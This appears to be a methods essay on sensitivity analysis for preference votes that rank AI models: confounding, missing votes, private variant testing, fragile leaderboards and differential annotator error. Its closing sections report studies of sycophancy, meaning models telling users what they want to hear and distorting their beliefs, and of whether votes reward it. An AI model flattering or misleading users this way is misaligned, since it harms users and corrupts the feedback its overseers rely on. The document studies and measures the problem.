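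Partial R² also handles many small confounders better than the E-value does. In the earlier example, four independent traits are each present in 52% of A's annotators and 40% of B's. If each trait adds 12 points to the win rate, together they explain about 6% of the variance on each side, far below 18%, and the bias is 4 × 0.12 × 0.12, or about 6 points. Unlike the bias factor, a share of variance weights each combination of traits by how common it is. Cinelli and Hazlett prove that the formula gives an upper limit for any group of confounders, including those with non-linear effects.

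*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) applies the same formulas to group averages when whole groups receive one treatment or the other, for example when each of a contractor's offices is assigned to judge a single model. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual votes, so both the model and any trait shared within an office explain a larger share of the variation that remains. A robustness value calculated from 20 office averages therefore can't be compared directly with one calculated from 2,000 votes.

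### From win rates to Bradley-Terry scores

Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas assume a linear regression, in which a trait adds a fixed number of points to the win rate. That fits the running example exactly, because leniency adds 40 points for both models. The Bradley-Terry model instead adds effects in log-odds, so impact times imbalance only approximates the bias. Leniency's impact in log-odds is about 1.85, which, multiplied by the imbalance of 0.60, gives a bias of 1.11, or 193 Elo points. Subtracting that from A's apparent lead of 143 would put B about 50 points ahead. An analyst who had recorded leniency and included it in the Bradley-Terry fit would find B about 45 points ahead.

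Here the error is small, but Bradley-Terry scores can also change after adjustment without any confounding, as odds ratios do. Even with equal mixes of annotators, leaving leniency out of the fit shrinks B's lead from 45 points to 37. An analyst therefore can't treat such a change as a pure measure of confounding when calculating the robustness value.

One way around this is to do the sensitivity analysis on win rates and convert only the result into ratings. Another is to add the hidden factor to the Bradley-Terry model as an assumed extra term. Γ fits the second approach because a factor that multiplies A's odds by at most Γ adds at most ln Γ to the difference in scores. On the Elo scale, a Γ of 1.15 adds up to 24 points. A 56% win rate is a lead of about 42 points, so at least about 18 would remain, before allowing for chance.

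*Long Story Short* (2021) extends the regression bounds beyond linear models to estimates that rely on flexible machine learning. In one example, on how demand responds to price, the robustness values that allow for chance were around 2% with a partly linear model and 1% with a fully flexible one. These values are so low that ordinary errors in measuring people's income could overturn the result. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a bound of the same product form that holds for any distribution, but the bound applies to a correlation rather than a difference in win rates.

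### Recorded factors as a benchmark

To interpret a robustness value of 0.18, the analyst needs some idea of how strong real confounders are. The usual approach is benchmarking, which compares the hidden factor with one that the study recorded. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held somewhat more favourable attitudes towards peace. The robustness value was 0.139. The attackers bombed villages crudely and knew little about individual residents, but they singled out women for sexual violence. Sex was therefore plausibly the best predictor, within a village, of who was harmed. A hidden factor as strong as sex would leave 77% of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32%, which might no longer be statistically significant.

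The argument depends on knowledge of how the attacks happened, which is needed to justify the claim that no hidden factor is stronger than sex. In *sensemakr*, a guide to software for sensitivity analysis, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn that assigning the recorded factor's partial R² to the hidden factor can greatly underestimate the bias. Omitting the hidden factor distorts the recorded factor's own link with the outcome, so they derive a corrected bound.

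"Three times as strong as age" can also mean different things, so a report that uses the phrase has to define it. In an invented variant of the running example, both teams recorded age. People over 40 made up 60% of A's annotators and 40% of B's, and being over 40 raised the win rate by 10 points, so adjusting for age cuts A's lead from 19 points to 17. If a hidden factor has three times the imbalance (60 percentage points) and three times the effect on the win rate (30 points), the bias is about 18 points and B comes out ahead. If it instead explains three times as much of the variance in both model assignment and votes as age does, Cinelli and Hazlett's bound limits the bias to about 7 points, and A keeps a lead of 10. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that there are many ways to define the relative importance of recorded and hidden factors, and that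 each leads to a different robustness check.

The more serious weakness is that the hidden factor may be nothing like the recorded ones. Measured by variance explained, leniency's link with the model is about nine times as strong as age's, and its link with the vote is about eleven times as strong. An analyst who considered three times the strength of age a generous allowance would have concluded that A's lead was safe. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from the formal literature that the bias from recorded factors may not indicate the bias from unrecorded ones. This problem is especially likely with annotator data, because companies record what is easy to ask, such as age and country, and seldom ask how someone judges an answer.

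Recorded factors can also look weak because they overlap. Veitch and Zaveri (2020), in *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis*, measure each factor's influence by removing it and seeing how much worse the predictions become. If several variables carry the same information, removing any one of them changes little, so they recommend removing related variables as a group. For annotators, that would mean treating education, profession and years of experience together as expertise. Their method places no restrictions on how the analyst models the recorded data. In a study of blood pressure drugs, they found that a hidden factor as influential as the patient's age could account for the whole apparent benefit, but one as influential as any other recorded group of variables could not.

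Chen and colleagues benchmarked unrecorded features of prompts against recorded ones in arena votes. The recorded features explained very little of the variation in votes, so a result that only a confounder many times as strong could reverse is less secure than it looks. Their more demanding version of the analysis is more informative because it specifies in absolute terms how much of the variation prompts might explain.

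### Hiding, simulating and bounding

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a simpler check on preference data to find which features of an answer predict that people will prefer it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. They coded each feature as +1, 0 or −1. A logistic regression on these codes predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

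Sharma and colleagues then tested for hidden factors by refitting the regression without one of the features, and repeated this for other features. If the remaining estimates had changed a lot, the omission of a feature nobody had thought of might also have changed them a lot. The estimates did change, but the broad pattern held. Agreement with the user's views stayed among the strongest predictors, though assertiveness was sometimes stronger.

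Any analyst with recorded features can easily run this check, but it is a mild test. Many of the 23 features overlap, as "truthful", "logically sound" and "better supported" surely do, so when one is hidden the others can stand in for it. Hiding them as a group would be a harder test, for the reason Veitch and Zaveri give. All the features also describe the text, so the check can't simulate a hidden trait of the annotator. It shows that the results survived the loss of each known feature, but not how strong an unknown one would have to be to reverse them.

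Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, did calculate thresholds, for approval on Reddit rather than votes on AI answers. From 11 million posts made in 2020, they estimated how the language of a post affects its chance of a score in the top quarter for its community that month. They adjusted for the author's history, the community and the time of posting. Standard software couldn't handle more than 100 language features at once, so they generated artificial confounders of increasing strength, added them to the model, and noted when each effect vanished:

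| Feature of the post | Change in the odds of a high score | Partial R² needed to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Framed to start a discussion | +43% | 0.16 |
| Easier to read | +40% | 0.15 |
| More questions | −29% | 0.13 |
| More toxic | −5% | 0.02 |

The changes in odds are for a one-standard-deviation increase. The strongest recorded confounder, the average score of the author's earlier posts, had a partial R² of 0.12. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a hidden factor is unlikely to be strong enough to remove the first three effects, but that the effect of toxicity is more fragile.

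The conclusion about toxicity is convincing, but the case for the other three is weaker than the comparison suggests. For questions, the margin between 0.13 and 0.12 is slight. The paper also names an unrecorded factor unlike any of the benchmarks. Many posts include pictures, which could influence both how someone words a post and how readers score it. The author's past scores are little help in judging how strong that influence is.

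Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply omitted-variable bounds to the question of how badly a language model might perform on data unlike its training data. The standard correction reweights the training examples to resemble the new ones. It adjusts only for differences captured by the model's representation of the text, so it misses others, such as the attributes of the people who labelled the texts. Lin and colleagues add a penalty for these omitted variables. The penalty grows with two assumed strengths (how well the omitted variables predict the model's errors and how much they differ between the old and new data) and with the correlation between the two.

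Lin and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, using competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The standard correction predicted better performance on the altered problems than the model achieved. To account for the gap, the omitted variables had to be much stronger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed only its surface. In two further experiments, they trained small models to minimise the worst-case error instead of the average. This helped up to a point, but guarding against an implausibly strong hidden factor reduced accuracy. On a scale that multiplies the assumed strengths together, the best setting was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a new website. Because the best setting differed more than tenfold between the two data sets, an analyst can't simply borrow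 a plausible strength from someone else's study.

The same approach could bound how much a reward model's errors might grow when its users differ from its annotators. For a comparison of two AI models, A and B, the bound has to apply to the difference between them, as Γ and the robustness value do. If an analyst calculates a worst case for each model separately, the two ranges may overlap even when A is better under every assumption about the hidden factor, because a shift in annotators that hurts A may hurt B just as much.

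## Which votes and which models reach the analysis

The E-value, Γ and the robustness value deal with distortions in the recorded votes, but some votes and models never reach the data. A visitor may read two answers and leave without voting, an analyst may drop the ties, a contractor may remove annotators who contradict themselves, and a developer may test many versions of a model and publish only one. Any of these can favour one model even if every remaining vote is sincere and correctly recorded.

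### People who leave without voting

Suppose an arena shows answers from models A and B side by side 1,000 times. Visitors vote 700 times, and A wins 406 of those votes (58%). A's share of all 1,000 comparisons would be 40.6% if the 300 people who left without voting would all have chosen B, and 70.6% if they would all have chosen A. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why people left. More traffic doesn't narrow them as long as 30% of visitors keep leaving.

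The bounds include both a clear win and a clear loss for A, so it helps to ask how lopsided the missing votes would have to be. If v is the share of comparisons that end in a vote and w is A's win rate in those votes, the models draw level when A's share of the missing votes is

$$m^* = \frac{0.5 - vw}{1-v} = \frac{0.5-0.406}{0.3} \approx 31.3\%$$

B is ahead only if A would have won less than about 31% of the missing votes, compared with 58% of the recorded ones.

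The same threshold can be expressed as a ratio of voting rates. If the 1,000 visitors were evenly split, 406 of the 500 who preferred A voted (81%), but only 294 of the 500 who preferred B did (59%). The ratio of these rates is 1.38, which equals A's observed odds of winning, 58 to 42. In general, a lead is spurious if this ratio equals the observed odds. For the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's text ranking in November 2026, the ratio is only 1.04, so voting rates of 73% and 70% would be enough to produce the lead.

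Analysts usually deal with missing votes by assuming that they resemble the recorded ones in some respect. Frauen and colleagues, in their work on nonparametric ranking, write S = 1 when a pair of models j and k receives a vote on a prompt x, and Y for the verdict. They assume that

$$P(Y_{jk}=c \mid X=x) = P(Y_{jk}=c \mid X=x,\, S_{jk}=1)$$

for every verdict c. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". People may skip some prompts more than others, as long as skipping a given prompt is unrelated to which answer they prefer.

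In an invented breakdown of the 1,000 comparisons, visitors often skip hard prompts, on which A does badly:

| Prompts | Comparisons | Votes | A's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 540 | 351 (65%) |
| Hard | 400 | 160 | 55 (34%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 406 (58%) |

If votes are missing at random within each kind of prompt, A would have won 65% of all 600 easy comparisons and 34% of all 400 hard ones. Its overall share would be 52.8% rather than 58%, so A would still lead, but by less.

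The condition fails if skipping depends on the preference itself. Someone who gets a useful answer from B to a hard question may leave without voting, while someone who got nothing useful from B stays to vote against it. The 52.8% figure would then be too high, and reweighting by difficulty would not correct it. For B to be ahead, A would have to win less than 23% of the missing votes on hard prompts, assuming votes on easy prompts are missing at random.

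*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which users talk to a model but often leave no rating. Its estimator predicts a rating for every conversation, then corrects the predictions using the conversations that users did rate, with more weight on the kinds that users seldom rate. It also accounts for the similarity between one person's conversations. The method still requires ratings to be missing at random given what the platform recorded about the user and the conversation. To test how much the results depend on this assumption, Zeng and colleagues suggest the robustness value, with an indicator for whether the user left a rating replacing the model indicator. The hidden factor then has to explain both who leaves a rating and what rating they give.

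### A bound for selective voting

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derived a bound for studies that observe only part of a population. It fits the running example, with its separate win rates of 72% for A and 53% for B, a ratio of 1.36. Suppose now that many annotators in both studies had left without voting. Let U be a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the prompt, that accounts for any link between leaving and the verdict. The bound uses four ratios:

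- V_A and V_B are the largest factors by which U can change A's and B's win rates.
- S_A is the largest factor by which some value of U is more common among voters than non-voters in A's study.
- S_B is the largest factor by which some value of U is more common among non-voters than voters in B's study.

The observed ratio can then exceed the true one by at most

$$\frac{V_A S_A}{V_A+S_A-1}\times\frac{V_B S_B}{V_B+S_B-1}$$

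Each half has the same form as the bias factor for confounding. Smith and VanderWeele apply the bound to a Brazilian study that linked Zika infection in pregnancy to microcephaly, an abnormally small head in newborns, with an odds ratio of 73.1. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. If access to medical care changed the risk of microcephaly twofold, and the two selection ratios were 1.7 and 1.5, the bound would be 1.51, and the odds ratio would still be at least 48.4 after correction for this bias.

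A lead among AI models is much smaller. If difficulty could change either model's win rate by a factor of 1.5 and both selection ratios were 1.3, the bound would be 1.17. Dividing 1.36 by it gives 1.16, so A would stay ahead. Smith and VanderWeele also give a summary measure like the E-value, the size that all four ratios must reach to explain away a result:

$$\sqrt{RR}+\sqrt{RR-\sqrt{RR}}$$

For the running example, the required strength is about 1.6, lower than the E-value of 2.06, because selection can raise A's win rate and lower B's at the same time. If voters gave both models higher win rates than non-voters would have, only the first half of the bound applies, and the required strength rises to 2.06. This would happen if people in both studies skipped hard prompts and both models did worse on those prompts.

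*SelectionBias* (2023), which describes software for such bounds, warns that the four ratios can be difficult to specify when several variables affect selection. The bound based on these ratios also doesn't depend on how many people left, so it would be the same at 3% as at 60%. But if only 3% had left each study, A's win rate over all comparisons would be between 69.8% and 72.8% and B's between 51.4% and 54.4%, so A would be ahead whatever the missing votes were. An analyst who knows how many comparisons ended without a vote should therefore compute the worst-case bounds first. For data that also have confounding and misrecorded outcomes, *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) gives one bound that covers all three problems.

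### Ties and screened annotators

Analysts also discard some votes that people cast. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways Chatbot Arena's calculation could treat ties. The standard version counts each tie as half a win for each model, and the alternative drops ties. This choice can't change which of two models is ahead when they are compared directly, because a tie gives both the same credit, but it can when they are compared through a third model. Suppose A wins 560 and loses 440 of 1,000 comparisons with a reference model, while B wins 300, loses 200 and ties 500. B is ahead by 60% to 56% if ties are dropped, but A is ahead by 56% to 55% if they count as half-wins. Frauen and colleagues' method can keep ties as a separate category, but the analyst still has to decide how much a tie counts.

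Contractors often remove annotators who contradict themselves, and some contradictory ratings do carry no information. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But removing such people can change the result. In PluriHarms, a data set in which people rated how harmful single prompts were from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that screening reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They report this figure for small samples of annotators, and the annotators weren't choosing between two models' answers, so it doesn't mean that screening would reverse 18.6% of comparisons between models.

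The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this as the shift caused by removing inconsistent annotators, but the detailed results report it as the gap between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

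Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends to accompany permissive judgements. The rating scale may produce part of that pattern, because a strict annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Screening would then favour strict annotators as well as careful ones. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so reweighting the remaining annotators by age or politics wouldn't restore the views that screening removed.

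Screening out inconsistent annotators could reverse a comparison between a model that refuses many requests and one that refuses few. If A, the model that refuses more, wins 54% of votes from the consistent half of annotators and 44% from the other half, it loses with 49% overall but wins after screening. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether screening improves reward models. Until someone settles it, a study that screens its annotators should also report the result without screening.

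### Model variants tested in private

Selection can also affect which models are analyzed. Singh and colleagues collected battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could see how each variant scored and then choose which one to release. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest score is likely to overstate how good that variant is.

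To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. But a developer can still exploit that noise by keeping the higher of two scores.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the simulation lets the variants differ. In Arena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points, and the gain faded as new votes came in. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since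 several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and Arena runs it.

A rough calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. With 1,000 votes per variant, the number after which Arena now sends developers a private report, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 22 points too high. If the site pooled those votes with 2,000 new ones, about 7 points of the error would remain, as much as the top model's lead in the text ranking in November 2026. Arena said in its reply that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

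Arena also argued that testing helps developers find their best model, which is a real improvement. If the true differences in quality between variants were as large as the chance differences in their scores, the winner would score about 31 points above the family's average, and half of that gap would be real. But the variant that an arena's visitors like most may not be the best one for other people. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). New votes from the same visitors would not remove that kind of advantage.

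Arena defended itself by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that developers can still test dozens of models and choose the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

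Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden tries a published lead could survive. They start from the case most favourable to a false lead, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival model. If z is the published lead divided by its standard error, the chance that the best of k variants would lead by at least that much is

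$$p_k(z)=E\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\right]$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, H is luck that all the variants share, and r is the correlation between their leads over the rival. The lead survives k tries if this chance is at most 5%.

The answer depends on how similarly the variants score. Near-identical variants that answer the same test questions get almost the same scores, so trying many of them gains little. When the scores are independent, each extra variant is another chance at a high score. Nobody outside the company can measure this similarity, so Yang and Chen plot the largest permissible k against the lowest correlation the analyst is willing to assume between any two variants.

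Their main example is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by automated tests instead of votes. The top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would survive 13 hidden tries if the correlation between the variants' scores were at least 0.42, 17 tries if it were at least 0.56, and 30 if it were at least 0.71. At 0.56, the lead would not survive 27 tries, the number of variants Meta tested on Chatbot Arena. Allowing for errors in the estimated inputs lowers the limit at 0.56 from 17 tries to 8. Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden tries to matter, since 391 of the 394 leads over the next model from another developer failed an ordinary significance test.

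Arenas are more exposed to this kind of selection because each variant meets different opponents, prompts and voters, so two copies of one model could score 17 points apart. In a public release of 135,632 arena battles, Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same developer. The leader was 2.47 standard errors ahead, enough to pass an ordinary test but not one that allows for 27 tries. If the scores are independent and equally precise, the formula gives a limit of about ten tries. This calculation is only an illustration, because the top two models came from the same developer.

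The curve doesn't estimate how many variants a developer tried. Its guarantee covers only variants fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if the developer sees the scores, builds new variants in response and tests again. A lead that survives shows only that at least one of the variants beats the rival, and that variant may not be the one the developer released.

Models can also drop out of the voting after they enter a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old votes, while newer models are judged on later prompts by pickier voters. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

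### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues tested rankings by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. In a Chatbot Arena data set of 57,477 votes, removing two put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets a low probability, so each one lowers the loser's score more than an expected defeat would.

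This test chooses which votes to remove by their effect on the ranking, without any evidence that they are mistaken or unrepresentative, so it measures fragility rather than bias. Suppose A beats B by 5,001 votes to 4,999 in a perfectly fair comparison. Removing three of A's wins reverses the order, although nothing was wrong with those votes. Now suppose A wins by 7,000 to 3,000 only because the site always displayed A's answers on the favoured side of the screen. Reversing that result would require removing 4,001 votes, so it would look very robust despite the bias.

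*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the test with other kinds of change. On the same data, its search changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order. Producing a new order that was clear of the models' confidence intervals took 13 times as many changes on average. The two-vote result therefore mostly reflects how close the top two models were, which a confidence interval would also show.

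Differences in how close the models' scores are also complicate comparisons between data sets. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that expert annotators and better questions made MT-bench more robust. But it included only six models, and they also found that leads are harder to overturn when scores are further apart. The experts' votes could still share a bias.

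The test helps find votes worth inspecting, especially where someone may have planted a few false ones. An AI judge rated the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena as atypical of user preferences. But an unusual preference can be sincere, and strong models sometimes lose to weak ones. An analyst who deleted these two votes for being surprising, while keeping similar upsets against other models, would introduce selection bias into the ranking.

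## When the preferred answer is not the better-aligned one

A sincere vote can still be poor evidence of alignment. If model A flatters people and model B corrects them, a voter may sincerely prefer A even though B is better aligned. Until now, "error" has meant a label that doesn't match the annotator's judgement. Here it also includes a judgement that favours the less aligned answer. Random assignment, blind comparison and a representative sample don't prevent this second kind of error.

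### Standards other than the vote

Calling a vote wrong requires some standard other than the vote. One is honesty, by which the better answer is true and makes clear what is uncertain. Another is harmlessness, to the user and to other people. A third is helpfulness on reflection, meaning that the person would still choose the answer after checking it or living with the results. These standards can conflict. For example, refusing to tell a pharmacist about lethal doses may be harmless, but it isn't helpful. "A is better aligned than B" is therefore incomplete without a standard. Votes will match some standards better than others, because most people can tell whether an answer suits them now but can't always tell whether its facts are right.

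An analyst could instead define the better-aligned answer as whichever one people choose. Votes then can't be wrong, but "aligned" adds nothing to "preferred".

Ghafouri and colleagues give one reason to doubt that votes measure alignment, which is that some responses may not express a preference. In the PRISM dataset, they examined 44 cases in which a person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as responses with no real opinion behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common responses without a real opinion are. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

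Others worry about when users give their ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later told Claude "it wasn't me".

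These conversations are concentrated in topics like relationships, where people may give more generous ratings anyway, so the higher approval doesn't prove that people were rewarding the harmful part. Asking people again later would miss some mistakes, since most users who had acted on a false belief still held it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss the defence of current practice that inconsistencies average out over many judgements. Whether they do depends on the kind of error.

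### Errors that shrink a lead and errors that reverse it

Let π be the share of comparisons in which A's answer is truly better by the chosen standard, leaving out ties. Let a be the chance that an annotator votes for A when A's answer is better, and b the chance that they vote for B when B's is. A's observed win rate is then

$$w = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

Epidemiologists use this formula for imperfect diagnoses. In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, a and b are the sensitivity and specificity of a diagnostic code.

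If annotators recognise both models' better answers equally often, a and b have the same value q, and the formula becomes

$$w-\tfrac12=(2q-1)\left(\pi-\tfrac12\right)$$

When annotators do better than chance, 2q − 1 is positive, so w and π lie on the same side of one half. Like random misclicks, errors of this kind shrink a lead but can't reverse it. In medical records, equal error rates in two groups have the same effect, reducing a true risk ratio of 2 to 1.46 in an example from *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*.

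A reversal requires differential error, which favours one model more than the other. Suppose A's answer is truly better in 45% of 1,000 comparisons. Annotators recognise this 85% of the time, but they recognise B's better answers only 64% of the time:

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is better | 383 | 67 | 450 |
| B's answer is better | 198 | 352 | 550 |
| All comparisons | 581 | 419 | 1,000 |

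A wins 58% of the votes even though the other model is better aligned. The annotators still do better than chance on both models' answers and are right in about 74% of all comparisons. This could happen if A always sounds warm and certain, so that people like its good answers and have trouble rejecting its bad ones.

Setting π to one half gives the break-even point:

$$a-b=2w-1$$

A 58% win rate for A is misleading if annotators' accuracy is more than 16 percentage points higher when A's answer is better than when B's is. In the example, the gap is 21 points. At a 51% win rate, a gap of just over 2 points is enough to make the result misleading.

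Differential error doesn't require favouritism. In another invented example, half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Annotators choose the better answer 95% of the time on easy prompts and 60% of the time on hard ones, whichever model wrote it. B is better on 60% of the easy prompts and A on 64% of the hard ones. A is therefore better in 52% of all comparisons, but it wins only 47% of the votes. Over all prompts, annotators recognise 73% of A's better answers and 82% of B's, because more of A's better answers are on hard prompts.

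### Bounds on differential error

An analyst rarely knows a and b, but *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) derives a bound that needs only the ratios between the two groups' error rates. The paper defines error in an outcome as differential if the exposure still helps predict the recorded outcome once the true outcome is known. For votes, the exposure is the model that wrote an answer, the true outcome is whether that answer was better, and the recorded outcome is whether it won the vote.

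Write s_A for the chance that A's answer wins when it is the better one, and f_A for the chance that it wins when it is the worse one, with s_B and f_B defined likewise. If A is truly at least as good as B, then

$$\text{true ratio} \ge \frac{\text{observed ratio}}{\max\left(s_A/s_B,\; f_A/f_B\right)}$$

The models can therefore be truly equal only if at least one of the two ratios is as large as the observed ratio. A reversal requires the same, provided B's better answers win more often than its worse ones.

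In the worked example, the observed ratio is 58/42, or 1.38. The ratio for better answers is 85/64, or 1.33, which is slightly too small to account for the lead. The ratio for worse answers is 36/15, or 2.4, which is more than enough. An analyst who checked only how often better answers win would miss the main source of the error.

This threshold is much lower than the one for confounding. VanderWeele and Li point out that an observed risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of 1.43, while differential error with a ratio of 1.1 is enough to explain it away. A's lead of 1.38 has an E-value of 2.11. Differential error can be weaker than confounding and still explain away a result because it acts on the vote directly, while a confounder's two effects only partly combine. VanderWeele and Li suggest that large differential errors may be uncommon in medicine, partly because researchers can often use objective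 outcomes such as death, but votes have no such objective record.

Because of sampling error, even less bias is needed to make a lead statistically insignificant. VanderWeele and Li apply a related bound to a study of 2,279 mothers in Peru, in which women with little social support during pregnancy had 1.51 times the odds of depression. Depression may have affected how women described their support. Under certain conditions, it would have to change the odds of reporting little support by a factor of 1.51 to explain the estimate, but a factor of 1.03 would be enough for the confidence interval to include 1. In the example with 1,000 votes, the lower confidence limit for A's win rate is 55%, so an error ratio of 1.22 would be enough to make A's lead statistically insignificant.

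### Whether flattery wins votes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If A is more sycophantic than B, people may forgive A's worse answers more readily, which raises f_A.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred in HH-RLHF. However, no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness. In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers per prompt, without internet access, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that argued convincingly for it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers didn't hold these misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether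 they could see through a false argument, not whether they liked being agreed with.

Agreement isn't always sycophantic, because sometimes the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. When one of two answers agreed more with the user, it won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a data set with annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strong where agreement was appropriate, and the researchers conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

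Their figures are less reassuring for prompts in which users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, the winning answer to these prompts was more agreeable than the loser more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers work at Meta, and some of them helped to build Community Alignment, so they have some interest in its doing well. Its annotators may also have thought more about values than Chatbot Arena's visitors do, in which case the format would explain part of the difference.

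HUMAINE gives the most recent estimates. For Prolific's June 2026 report, AI judges scored conversations for sycophancy, length and substance, meaning how well the model achieved the user's goal. The table shows how much the odds of winning change when a model scores one standard deviation higher relative to its opponent:

| Feature | All votes pooled | After adjusting for each model's strength |
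|---|---|---|
| Substance | × 1.49 | × 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | × 1.33 | × 1.12 |
| Length | × 0.94 | × 0.96 |

On the log-odds scale, the fall from 1.33 to 1.12 means that about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy comes from differences between models. The pooled figure is higher than the adjusted one, which implies that models that win for other reasons also tend to flatter more. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so extra flattery from them would lower the pooled figure. Noise in the AI judges' scores may also account for some of the fall, since adjusting for the models removes much of the real variation and leaves the noise. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on the pooled votes could overestimate how much people value flattery.

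An effect of 1.12 can reverse a comparison only when the two models are close. If A's answers are always one standard deviation more sycophantic than B's and otherwise equal, A wins 52.8% of votes, a lead of about 20 Elo points. B would have to be nearly half a standard deviation better in substance to draw level. If it were only 0.3 standard deviations better, it would still lose, with 49% of the votes. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from its ranking, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one, though Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

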